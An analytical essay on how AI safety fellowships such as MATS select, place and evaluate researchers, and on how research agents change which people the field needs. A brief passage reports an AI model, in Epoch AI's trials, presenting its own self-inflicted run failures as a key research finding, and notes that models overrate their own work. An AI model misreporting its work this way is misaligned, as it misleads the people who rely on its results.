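An application, a test and an interview together give a selector at most a few hours of evidence. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application, according to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. A former supervisor has watched the applicant get stuck, recover and drop bad ideas over several months. An employer who knows that supervisor also knows whether they praise everybody. A familiar name is attractive because a weak hire is more damaging when supervision is scarce, as described in the MATS interviews in the third section.

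Inexperienced recruiters may rely on familiar names even more. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that many organisations assign hiring to staff with no expertise in it, who avoid risks because they are unsure what a good candidate looks like.

The AI safety field has misjudged capable people. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes a researcher who was twice turned down for an OpenAI internship without an interview and later received offers from AI labs. Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR now can't find enough staff, never reached the interview stage for an internship at a big technology company. One AI lab ended Barnes's temporary post and offered a very junior operations job instead. These accounts come from people who eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often selectors are wrong.

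Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 250 named a referee at an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026). The gap doesn't prove favouritism, since people who have worked in the field usually know more about it and may have better evidence of their ability.

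But the reference itself may add little to reviewers' scores. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) looked at an earlier cohort and found that mentors gave fellows with a well-connected referee an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the rest. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, however, knowing about the referee did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. If that held for larger groups, a mentor choosing between two applicants with equal scores would have no reason to prefer the one with the better-connected referee.

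Outsiders can't easily get references that AI safety mentors know how to judge. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) lists two referees: a manager from an internship at an insurance company and a professor who had supervised a first-author paper outside AI safety. Both knew the applicant's work well, but a mentor in Berkeley would still have had to guess how much weight to give their praise.

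Living far from Berkeley, London or Washington makes it harder to meet people whose praise would influence selectors. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States or Europe, particularly Britain, and that the very few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. Larkin lists several programmes that pay for housing, travel or visas, but applicants may still be unable to get a visa in time, leave a family, or give up a secure job for three months of work with no promise of another. The South African engineer handed in notice the Monday after MATS made its offer and had six weeks to leave a rented flat. A remote fellowship is easier to join, and its mentor can become an outsider's first well-known referee.

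The application process can also favour people with free time and reliable equipment, neither of which is a measure of research ability. The South African applicant found that several programmes set their second-round deadlines for the same weekend, which is particularly hard on anyone with a full-time job. During one timed test, the monitoring software cancelled the session without explanation, and the applicant could submit the work only because they had recorded their own screen. Another test rejected the applicant's home internet connection, so they used mobile data for a three-hour video call.

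### Proposed fixes

Passing promising rejected applicants to other programmes is the cheapest proposal. In summer 2026, MATS's mentors ranked 189 people but MATS made only 126 offers, so 63 people whom at least one mentor had wanted did not get one. In the illustration with 2,500 applicants, the next 75 on the list would include about nine of the true best 75, compared with about two in a random group of 75. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that other programmes could invite such people straight to an interview. The South African engineer wanted rejected applicants to receive a letter with their specific strengths, weaknesses and the reason for the rejection, which another programme could use.

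*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* raises doubts about this. Programmes may not trust each other's judgement, staff may not have time to match people with alternatives, and applicants tailor their forms so heavily that it is hard to tell where else they would fit. A shared database is in development, but the author was unsure whether it would comply with data-protection law.

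The proposed database would record what kind of reject each applicant was, and its categories include "long-shots" as well as near-misses. The negative labels could do harm. If five programmes consult the same label, a capable person whom the first misjudged loses most of the benefit of applying to the other four. Listing only people worth a second look seems much safer.

A common application form would spare people from writing much the same answers seven times, and shared deadlines could prevent clashes. American medicine goes further and assigns new doctors to hospitals through a central match, in which applicants and hospitals rank each other. In the NRMP (2026) match, 48,050 people submitted rankings and 38,354 of them, about 80%, got a first-year post. A central match for fellowships would stop one person from holding several offers while others wait, but it wouldn't create any places.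 If the programmes also shared a single score, they would all make the same mistakes, but they could share the form and still have different people judge the answers.

Short work trials improve accuracy more directly. If every applicant in the illustration also did a trial that predicted performance as well as the screening score, and its errors were independent of the score's, the combined correlation would rise from 0.5 to about 0.63. The programme would then admit 21 or 22 of the best 75 instead of 15. But trials take applicants' time and selectors' attention, so in practice only people who pass the first screen can do them, and capable applicants whom it wrongly rejects never get a trial.

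MATS tried a short exercise on research taste with 393 of the finalists. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) found that a finalist whom mentors ranked outscored one they didn't rank about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The application score did about as well, and the two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should help. However, mentors seem to have known the exercise scores, which may have influenced their rankings, and nobody yet knows whether the exercise predicts how well people do research. AI misuse is another problem for take-home exercises. MATS flagged 24 people for it, and their average score was almost identical to that of the people in the top category.

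A longer trial with a mentor would be harder to fake. The four-week trials that some employers proposed to MATS Research would also let a programme check its first impressions. The programme could offer a few of these trials to randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off, as a cheaper version of the test proposed in the second section. The people judging the work shouldn't know the applicants' original scores.

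Employers would learn more about former fellows if fellowships ended with a standard mentor evaluation. The evaluation would be based on months of work, and an employer could compare a mentor's praise for one fellow with the marks that mentor gave others. But a long form may contain less information than it appears to. When MATS had mentors rate fellows on four qualities, a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation, which suggests that mentors who liked a fellow marked them up on everything. An employer might learn more from a few written examples of what the fellow did without help than from another set of scores. Mentor evaluations also don't help applicants who have yet to find a mentor.

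## What happens to people who are accepted and people who are turned away

A good evaluation from a mentor shows that a fellow can do research, but not whether they learned to do it on the fellowship. People who think able researchers are scarce suspect that fellowships mostly pick people who would have succeeded anyway. People who think the field lacks institutions believe that mentors, colleagues and a salary turn capable newcomers into researchers, and that many rejected applicants would have done as well with the same help. Testing these views requires information about both accepted and rejected applicants, but programmes publish a good deal about the first group and almost nothing about the second.

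### Where alumni work

The best-known figures come from a recruitment post for the summer 2026 cohort, in which MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. When MATS advertised an earlier cohort, and again in a mid-2026 announcement, it limited both percentages to people who had graduated before 2025. The percentages therefore leave out everyone who finished in 2025 or 2026, when more fellows were competing for jobs. This means the 80% can't be applied to the total of 446 fellows given in the post, or to the more than 630 researchers MATS had trained by August 2026.

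MATS explained its method more fully in a 2024 analysis of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Only 72 alumni, or 46%, completed its survey. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. In that total, an independent researcher living on savings counts the same as an employee of an AI company. One respondent had spent years applying for any safety job that fitted their constraints, and had found short-term grants too stressful.

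A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't respond work on alignment, and 90% if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys.

Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers nine fellowships, including MATS, Pivotal and the policy-focused GovAI. Clay collected 647 alumni LinkedIn profiles and found that about 80% of these people were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement about which jobs counted, and described it as a rough indication. The profiles cover an estimated third to half of all alumni. If they cover only a third, the share of all alumni still working in AI safety could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. One reader noticed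 that Clay had found only 218 of MATS's 446 alumni, and suspected that people who leave AI safety stop listing the fellowship on their profiles.

Clay's firmer finding is that 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship. The share was 20% at ERA, a research fellowship, and 7% at MATS. These people are still working on AI safety but have not yet found a permanent place in it. One reader wondered how many of them mainly needed the money, and another thought that several fellowships in a row were no worse than several student internships.

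Most of the other published figures come from programmes that use them to attract applicants. Pivotal names employers of its 129 alumni but gives no placement rate, and it warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes accounts from twelve of its more than 200 fellows, one of whom credits the programme with making a big difference compared with what would have happened without it.

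### What fellows think the programme changed

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 10% thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8% thought it had made one much better.

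The fellows valued their peers more than the stipend. Of the fellows, 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Nearly a third would have come without a stipend. A few thought the programme had downsides for them. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another came away feeling that they didn't belong in the field.

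Without MATS, some fellows might have done similar work with less help. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows how they might otherwise have spent the season, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned a technology job unrelated to alignment (they could give more than one answer). Kidd has argued that fellows should be compared with a junior researcher who gets a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes to find a mentor there. If that comparison is right, a fellowship's benefit is what it adds to a grant, which is less than its benefit to someone who would otherwise have left the field.

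MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper bound. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common single answer, though MATS says in its summary that connections and validation dominate, which is true only if the last three are added together. The distinction matters because new skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger CV may only change which candidate gets a job.

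The survey's employment figures need more caution. Its table lists all 18 respondents from the most recent cohort as working at leading AI companies and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations. These categories may overlap, but the summary gives a much lower range for safety organisations, so neither the table nor the summary is a sound basis for a placement rate.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses publication records, which don't depend on who answers a survey. In one 2024–25 cohort, 37 of 46 fellows had at least one recorded publication, compared with 12 of 87 in a cohort that had finished only recently. For the two latest cohorts in the analysis, the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publication record was the strongest predictor of later publication. This pattern would appear if MATS picked people who already knew how to publish,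 but it would also appear if MATS helped everyone equally.

### Why placement rates don't show what a programme achieved

A programme's placement rate doesn't show how many people it added to AI safety. Suppose 80 of its 100 fellows end up working in the field, a placement rate of 80%. The programme added ten people if 70 of those 80 would have done so anyway, but 60 if only 20 would have.

The benefit to the field may be smaller than the benefit to the fellows. Suppose the programme helped 60 people get jobs, but employers would have filled 50 of those jobs with other capable applicants. The field would then have gained ten workers, and perhaps slightly better ones in the other 50 jobs. The gap is largest if the main constraint is a shortage of supervisors, because fellows then compete for a nearly fixed number of places.

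Founders can avoid this problem because a new organisation creates jobs. The 10% of MATS alumni who co-founded something may matter more than the 80% who stayed in the field. Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus and mentor, has said that Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. If he is right, Apollo alone may be worth many ordinary placements. But MATS attracts people who want to start organisations, and nobody has shown how many of the founders would have started one without the programme.

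### What a near-miss comparison would show

The applicants whom a programme only just accepts are usually very similar to those it only just rejects. If the accepted group does much better several years later, the programme probably made the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a jump in outcomes at the cut-off. If *s* is an applicant's score and *c* is the cut-off, the estimated effect is

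average outcome just above *c* − average outcome just below *c*.

A small jump in outcomes at the acceptance cutoff would suggest that fellowships mostly pick people who would succeed anyway. A large jump would show that being accepted matters for borderline applicants, though it might matter more or less for the strongest.

No AI safety programme appears to have published such a comparison, or any follow-up of the careers of people it rejected. The closest evidence is MATS's comparison of returning applicants with first-timers. Even among applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. MATS plays down this remaining gap, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. But MATS didn't record how far returning applicants had got in their previous attempt, and the figures leave out everyone who gave up.

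MATS already has the lists it needs to attempt a proper comparison. In 2028, it could use public profiles and publications to compare the 63 people whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 but who got no offer with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got one. If 80% of the accepted group and 60% of the rejected group were then working in AI safety, the difference would be 20 points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 16. Data from one cohort could reliably reveal only effects of about 22 points or more. Combining four cohorts of the same size would lower that minimum to about 11 points.

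A study comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off would have to use the cut-offs in the mentors' own ranked lists, and MATS would have to combine many small lists. The application score largely decided who reached the final stage, but its cut-off wouldn't work for this comparison. MATS found that mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers who got through, so people just above and just below that cut-off had nearly the same chance of a fellowship, close to zero.

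Rejected applicants also find other routes. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got into MATS after rejections from two other fellowships and from eight of the nine MATS mentors or teams they had applied to. Those two fellowships would have counted this applicant as rejected. Comparing a fellowship's accepted and rejected applicants would therefore measure its advantage over their next best option, and would understate the value of fellowships in general.

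Competition for jobs would make a fellowship's effect on the field look larger than it is. Suppose two equally good applicants want the only job available, and each has a 50% chance of getting it. A fellowship accepts one of them, and the employer then always chooses the fellow. The fellow is employed and the rejected applicant isn't, but the field still has one employee, as it would have without the fellowship. A near-miss study would need to count new jobs as well as the applicants who find work.

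Some organisations already identify the people such a study would follow. Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* describes a three-day programme for experienced professionals that received more than 700 applications and turned away some top candidates for lack of space. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a comparison of rejection letters, the workshop sent its top rejected applicants a separate letter. The training programme ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one for applicants who were nearly accepted. Almost every organisation tells people to reapply, but the comparison doesn't include how many do.

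### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

AI safety lacks a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants, but researchers who study scientific careers have made one. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed 561 junior scientists whose scores were just good enough to win a grant from the US National Institutes of Health and 623 who just missed it. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, for a grant worth $1.3 million on average. The two groups had been indistinguishable on 11 measures, including earlier publications, citations and the reputation of their institutions.

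Narrowly missing the grant raised an applicant's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by 12.6 percentage points. But the applicants who narrowly missed it and stayed published as many papers as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

The departure of weaker near-misses probably doesn't explain the gap on its own. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-misses still did better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the setback itself improved the work of those who persevered. This is surprising, and their most careful estimate of the effect on hit papers only just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.041).

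The near-misses' higher dropout rate and the better papers by those who stayed may roughly cancel out. If 90% of winners and 77.4% of near-misses stayed active, and everyone who stayed published equally often, the near-miss group would have produced about 4% more hit papers in total. The 90% is an assumption, but other plausible values also give a difference close to zero.

For AI safety, this is evidence that people just below a cut-off can be as capable as those just above it, and that a rejection can drive them away. It gives less support to the idea that institutional backing makes people better researchers, because the winners had more money but their papers were no better. However, the NIH applicants already had years of training and a track record, and most had an institution to return to. Someone rejected by a fellowship may have neither a mentor nor a job in the field, and so have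 less chance to learn from the setback. Most rejected fellowship applicants are also far below the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to such people.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found a more lasting disadvantage among applicants for an early-career grant in the Netherlands. Those who scored just below the threshold won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. Bol's *Inequality in science funding* (2018) reports that narrow winners from 2000 to 2008 had a 50% greater chance of being a professor by the start of 2018.

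At the NIH, by contrast, the difference in funding had disappeared by the second five years. The Dutch and American studies also measured different things. Grants and professorships depend on what committees think of a candidate, and committees can easily notice a previous award, so a person without one can do equally good work and still receive less support. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British applicants, fits this pattern. Winners later attracted more research income, but their academic output was otherwise no different overall. Women who won did gain more citations and influence than women who didn't.

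The Dutch result suggests a risk in treating one fellowship as a qualification for the next, or for a job. If employers treat a MATS place as proof of ability, a small difference in application scores can grow into a large difference in careers, and the high placement rate will seem to confirm that MATS chose well. Bol suggested that funders question whether earlier grants should count as evidence of merit, and that they encourage people who narrowly missed out to apply again. An AI safety programme could contact these applicants very cheaply. But the Dutch applicants had later grants to apply for, and encouragement is less useful if the field has no more supervised places the following year.

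### Gifted teenagers from poorer countries

A near-miss study can only include people who applied. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) starts much earlier in people's lives, with 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. It links each competitor's score to later doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics, and compares people from richer and poorer countries who earned the same score.

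The results support part of each side's case. Points on the hardest problems predicted later mathematical research particularly well. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. Unusual ability seems to be real, measurable early and important, as the scarcity view holds. But competitors from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally high scorers from rich countries. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, in a group where 22% earned one overall.

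Agarwal and Gaule roughly estimated that without this disadvantage, all Olympiad competitors together would have produced 10% more publications and received 17% more citations. The gain is modest partly because about half of the competitors came from rich countries. The estimates leave out talented teenagers who never reached the competition, so Agarwal and Gaule regard them as a lower bound on the effect of coming from a poor country.

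Agarwal and Gaule also compared competitors who scored just above and just below the cutoff for a medal or a better medal. In their online appendix, they estimate that reaching the cutoff raised the chance of a mathematics doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points either way, so a large effect is unlikely. Unlike a fellowship, a medal brings prestige but no salary or supervisor, so this result gives some reason to think that support matters more than the credential. The Dutch study is a reason for caution, because its winners received both, and either could explain their advantage.

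The comparison with AI safety is loose because fellowships have no measure of research ability comparable to the Olympiad's, which gives everyone the same problems and a score out of 42. Competitors from poorer countries may also have chosen other careers for reasons a research institution couldn't change, such as needing to support their families. The disadvantage could be larger in AI safety, where experiments require expensive computing power and many jobs are in a few cities. MATS accepts all nationalities and says that roughly half its fellows are international, but that doesn't show how equally able applicants from different countries fare. A programme could find out by giving all applicants the same work test and following those with equal scores, including the ones it rejects.

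## How AI that does research changes which people are needed

A follow-up of rejected applicants would take years, and by then employers may want different people. Most of the evidence on what AI safety lacks dates from 2024 and 2025, when people still wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do much of this work. If they can do the work of trained juniors, training more juniors adds little, even if there were too few juniors in 2025.

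### What employers expected in 2025

The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior staff to carry out technical work within two to five years. They thought research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more. AI companies admitted that within a few years automation would largely replace the skills of Iterators, who run experiments quickly.

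Interviewees also said senior engineers used coding agents far better than juniors did. Experienced engineers noticed and corrected an agent's bad designs, while juniors often accepted the code and somebody later had to rewrite it. The forecast is a little more credible because it is awkward for MATS, which trains juniors. But agents have improved a great deal since the interviews.

### How long a task agents can finish

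METR measures agents by the length of task they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the agent's chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

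*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, about the size of a task a supervisor might give a new employee.

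The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed those 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A 50% success rate is most useful when someone can check the answer quickly. If a test shows which attempts worked, a researcher can discard the failures and run the agent again. Without a test, someone has to read every attempt.

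Agents seem to manage much shorter tasks in ordinary research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in November OpenAI reported that agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models.

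Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success, which is closer to what an employer wants from a junior. For the same models, estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One objection is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were impossible at every length, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Even so, the METR figure is a poor guide to how much of a junior's job an agent can take over.

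### What faster research at AI companies implies

The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR investigated the company from the inside and found that its models' capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. But METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

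Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Better models come from better software and from more computing power for training, so if computing power grew at its usual rate, software progress must have sped up by more than the overall figure, perhaps two to three times. Suppose labour (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*C*) matter equally:

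software progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*).

If *C* stays on its old path, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

The same formula gives a smaller gain for a safety group that has agents but no extra computing power. Ten times the labour would yield about 3.2 times the progress. Each experiment would then matter more, and so would the people who choose which experiments to run.

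### Whether agents have research taste

MATS's interviewees expected taste to remain valuable once execution became easy. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that assumption by giving 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. One problem, making models resist hostile prompts, was close to safety work. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent did the programming each time. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

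The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. MATS held its interviews in the quarter when this speedup began, so the interviewees probably hadn't seen much of it.

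The quality of the models' final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The experts also had to design their experiments without AI, but an employer would usually compare an agent with a person who can use one.

The problems came with a clear score, which safety research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest humans first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

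The models also didn't choose the problems, and choosing problems is the part of taste that Wentworth and others think is rare. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the human ones, so TasteVal can't distinguish a good researcher from the unusual kind that proponents of the scarcity view have in mind.

METR has also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet within a year, models have improved at designing tests from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Both findings about test design could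 be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being worth using.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its staff's work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements in October, but that Epoch would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

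By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they rated their own output above better human work. Overrating their own work makes it harder to leave agents to check one another, which matters a lot for staffing.

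### Juniors, seniors and outsiders

These results are compatible with quite different conclusions about whom the field needs. Suppose a senior researcher has 12 hours a week for supervision.

| How the projects run | Senior's time per project | Projects at once |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors without agents | 4 hours | 3 |
| Agents that need heavy checking | 6 hours | 2 |
| Agents that need light checking | 2 hours | 6 |
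| Juniors who each check agents on two projects | 2 hours | 6 |

Agents make juniors redundant only if the agents' work needs so little checking that a junior saves the senior no time. In the table, that happens at two hours of checking per project, when juniors add to salaries without increasing the number of projects. Epoch AI's results suggest that open-ended work still needs more checking than that. But Epoch AI removed a basic chart task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Agents can take over a junior's job one task at a time in this way, long before any model could do the whole job.

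If AI lets a senior researcher direct several times as many projects, the field gets more research from the same people. The shortage of supervisors may then seem less severe even as each supervisor becomes more valuable, since an extra one adds six projects instead of three. The senior researcher would still need enough good questions and computing power, and would have to catch the errors that agents miss. This future fits the view that able researchers are scarce. Kairos and Constellation already think that additional researchers bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%, and that AI may automate safety research earlier than most other work.

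Agents most help outsiders who mainly lacked programmers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, is a small example. One person tested how much METR's results depended on its estimates of human completion times. AI wrote practically all the code, and the analysis ideas came from the person and the AI together. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A few years ago, a reanalysis like this might have needed a collaborator who could program.

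It also stopped where more code could not help. METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and only METR has the data to check. Other outsiders will lack computing power, though modest experiments are now fairly cheap. At TasteVal's $282 per attempt, $10,000 would pay for about 35 attempts. Large-scale use costs far more, and some OpenAI researchers run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

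An outsider with poor judgement can use the same agents to produce polished but mistaken work. The interviewees complained about juniors who accept bad code, and the problem is probably worse for someone with no senior colleague to catch it. Readers will also have more work to judge. Working code is now much weaker evidence that an applicant can program, so grantmakers and mentors may have to spend longer assessing each person or rely even more on people they know.

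### Hiring in 2026

Job adverts show few openings for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June, excluding the leading AI companies. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were early-career, even counting every job that had "intern", "fellow" or "junior" in its title or asked for two years' experience or less. Jobs with explicitly senior titles made up 46%.

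A single day's adverts can't show that agents caused this. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, an analysis with figures from 2023, had already noted a lack of entry-level positions and said that employers often wanted very experienced people without advertising for them. A shortage of supervisors would produce the same pattern. Agents would be a more likely cause if the share of junior jobs had fallen since 2023, especially at the organisations that use agents most.

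The wider technology industry gives some reason to expect such a fall. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites a report that 12 large companies hire about 65% fewer new graduates and other beginners than in 2019, though much of that period came before coding agents were useful. *AI Does the Junior Work Now. So How Does Anyone Get In?* (2026) cites a more careful payroll study, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same jobs held steady. Overall, American graduate hiring still rose by 5.6% in 2026.

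METR was still struggling to find people in August, even though its own measurements show agents improving quickly. This suggests that agents hadn't yet removed its need for experienced staff, but it is weak evidence about the need for beginners.

### Where future seniors would learn

The senior researchers in the supervision arithmetic above start as juniors, so a field that stops hiring juniors eventually runs short of people to direct its AI agents. Each employer still has a reason to stop, because it pays to train juniors who may be working for another organisation when they become senior a few years later.

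Recruiting experienced people from elsewhere would postpone the problem, though other industries are cutting junior jobs too. SofiaBalderson (2026), in *AI, Talent, and the Future of Animal Advocacy*, expects the animal movement to rely more on such recruits and on fellowships, volunteering and other training outside employment. AI safety already has far more fellowships than most small fields, and donors pay for them whether or not employers need junior staff. But mentors take part partly because fellows get research done. If an agent can do the same experiments for a few hundred dollars, some mentors may decide a fellow isn't worth their time, so programmes may have to pay them to teach.

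How much this matters depends on how long human judgement stays better than models' judgement. If models keep getting better at choosing experiments at the current rate, a newcomer who needs five years to become a good supervisor may be too late to be useful as one. If progress slows on problems without a clear score, the field will badly need good supervisors in the 2030s and has to train them now.

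Agents could also speed up the training. People learn taste partly by choosing an experiment, seeing the result and working out why they were wrong, and an agent can shorten that cycle from weeks to days. The danger is that newcomers may let the agent choose the experiments too. A fellowship could test this by having half its fellows write down each experiment and the result they expect before consulting an agent. At the end, all the fellows would work on the same research problem without AI.

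## The case for and against independent research

AI agents can now do some of the work for which an independent researcher once needed colleagues, but the researcher still needs an income from someone who trusts them enough to provide it. People often call such researchers "uncredentialed", which can mean that they have no degree, no track record that others can inspect, or nobody in the field who can vouch for them. Funders often overlook a missing degree, but they are much less willing to pay someone who has neither a track record nor a referee.

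### What funders will overlook

Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) is a widely shared guide to this route. It summarises what Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, looked for in applications for alignment research. Applicants usually needed one of three things, none of which was a degree: an application that showed a real understanding of the problem and a real plan, which was rare; a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted; or online writing that showed the same understanding of the problem.

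OpenAI treats degrees similarly in its Safety Fellowship. It prioritises research ability, technical judgement and execution over "specific credentials", but requires every applicant to supply referees.

A 2019 discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, shows how someone could win a grant with no public work. A reader had noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers in the fund's last two rounds had little or no online presence. A fund manager replied that few people who wrote about alignment online had applied, and that some grantees had come through a colleague's networking. These grantees hadn't needed a public record because someone connected with the fund already knew them. One online writer whom the reader wanted funded had applied unsuccessfully. That applicant had no referees and, at the time, no public posts, but had also put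 little effort into the application and told the fund they didn't really need the money, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

*Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* describes a partial exception. Its writer won a grant from the same fund with no machine-learning experience beyond half of an online course, but did have some track record from three and a half years as a software engineer, including 18 months at Amazon.

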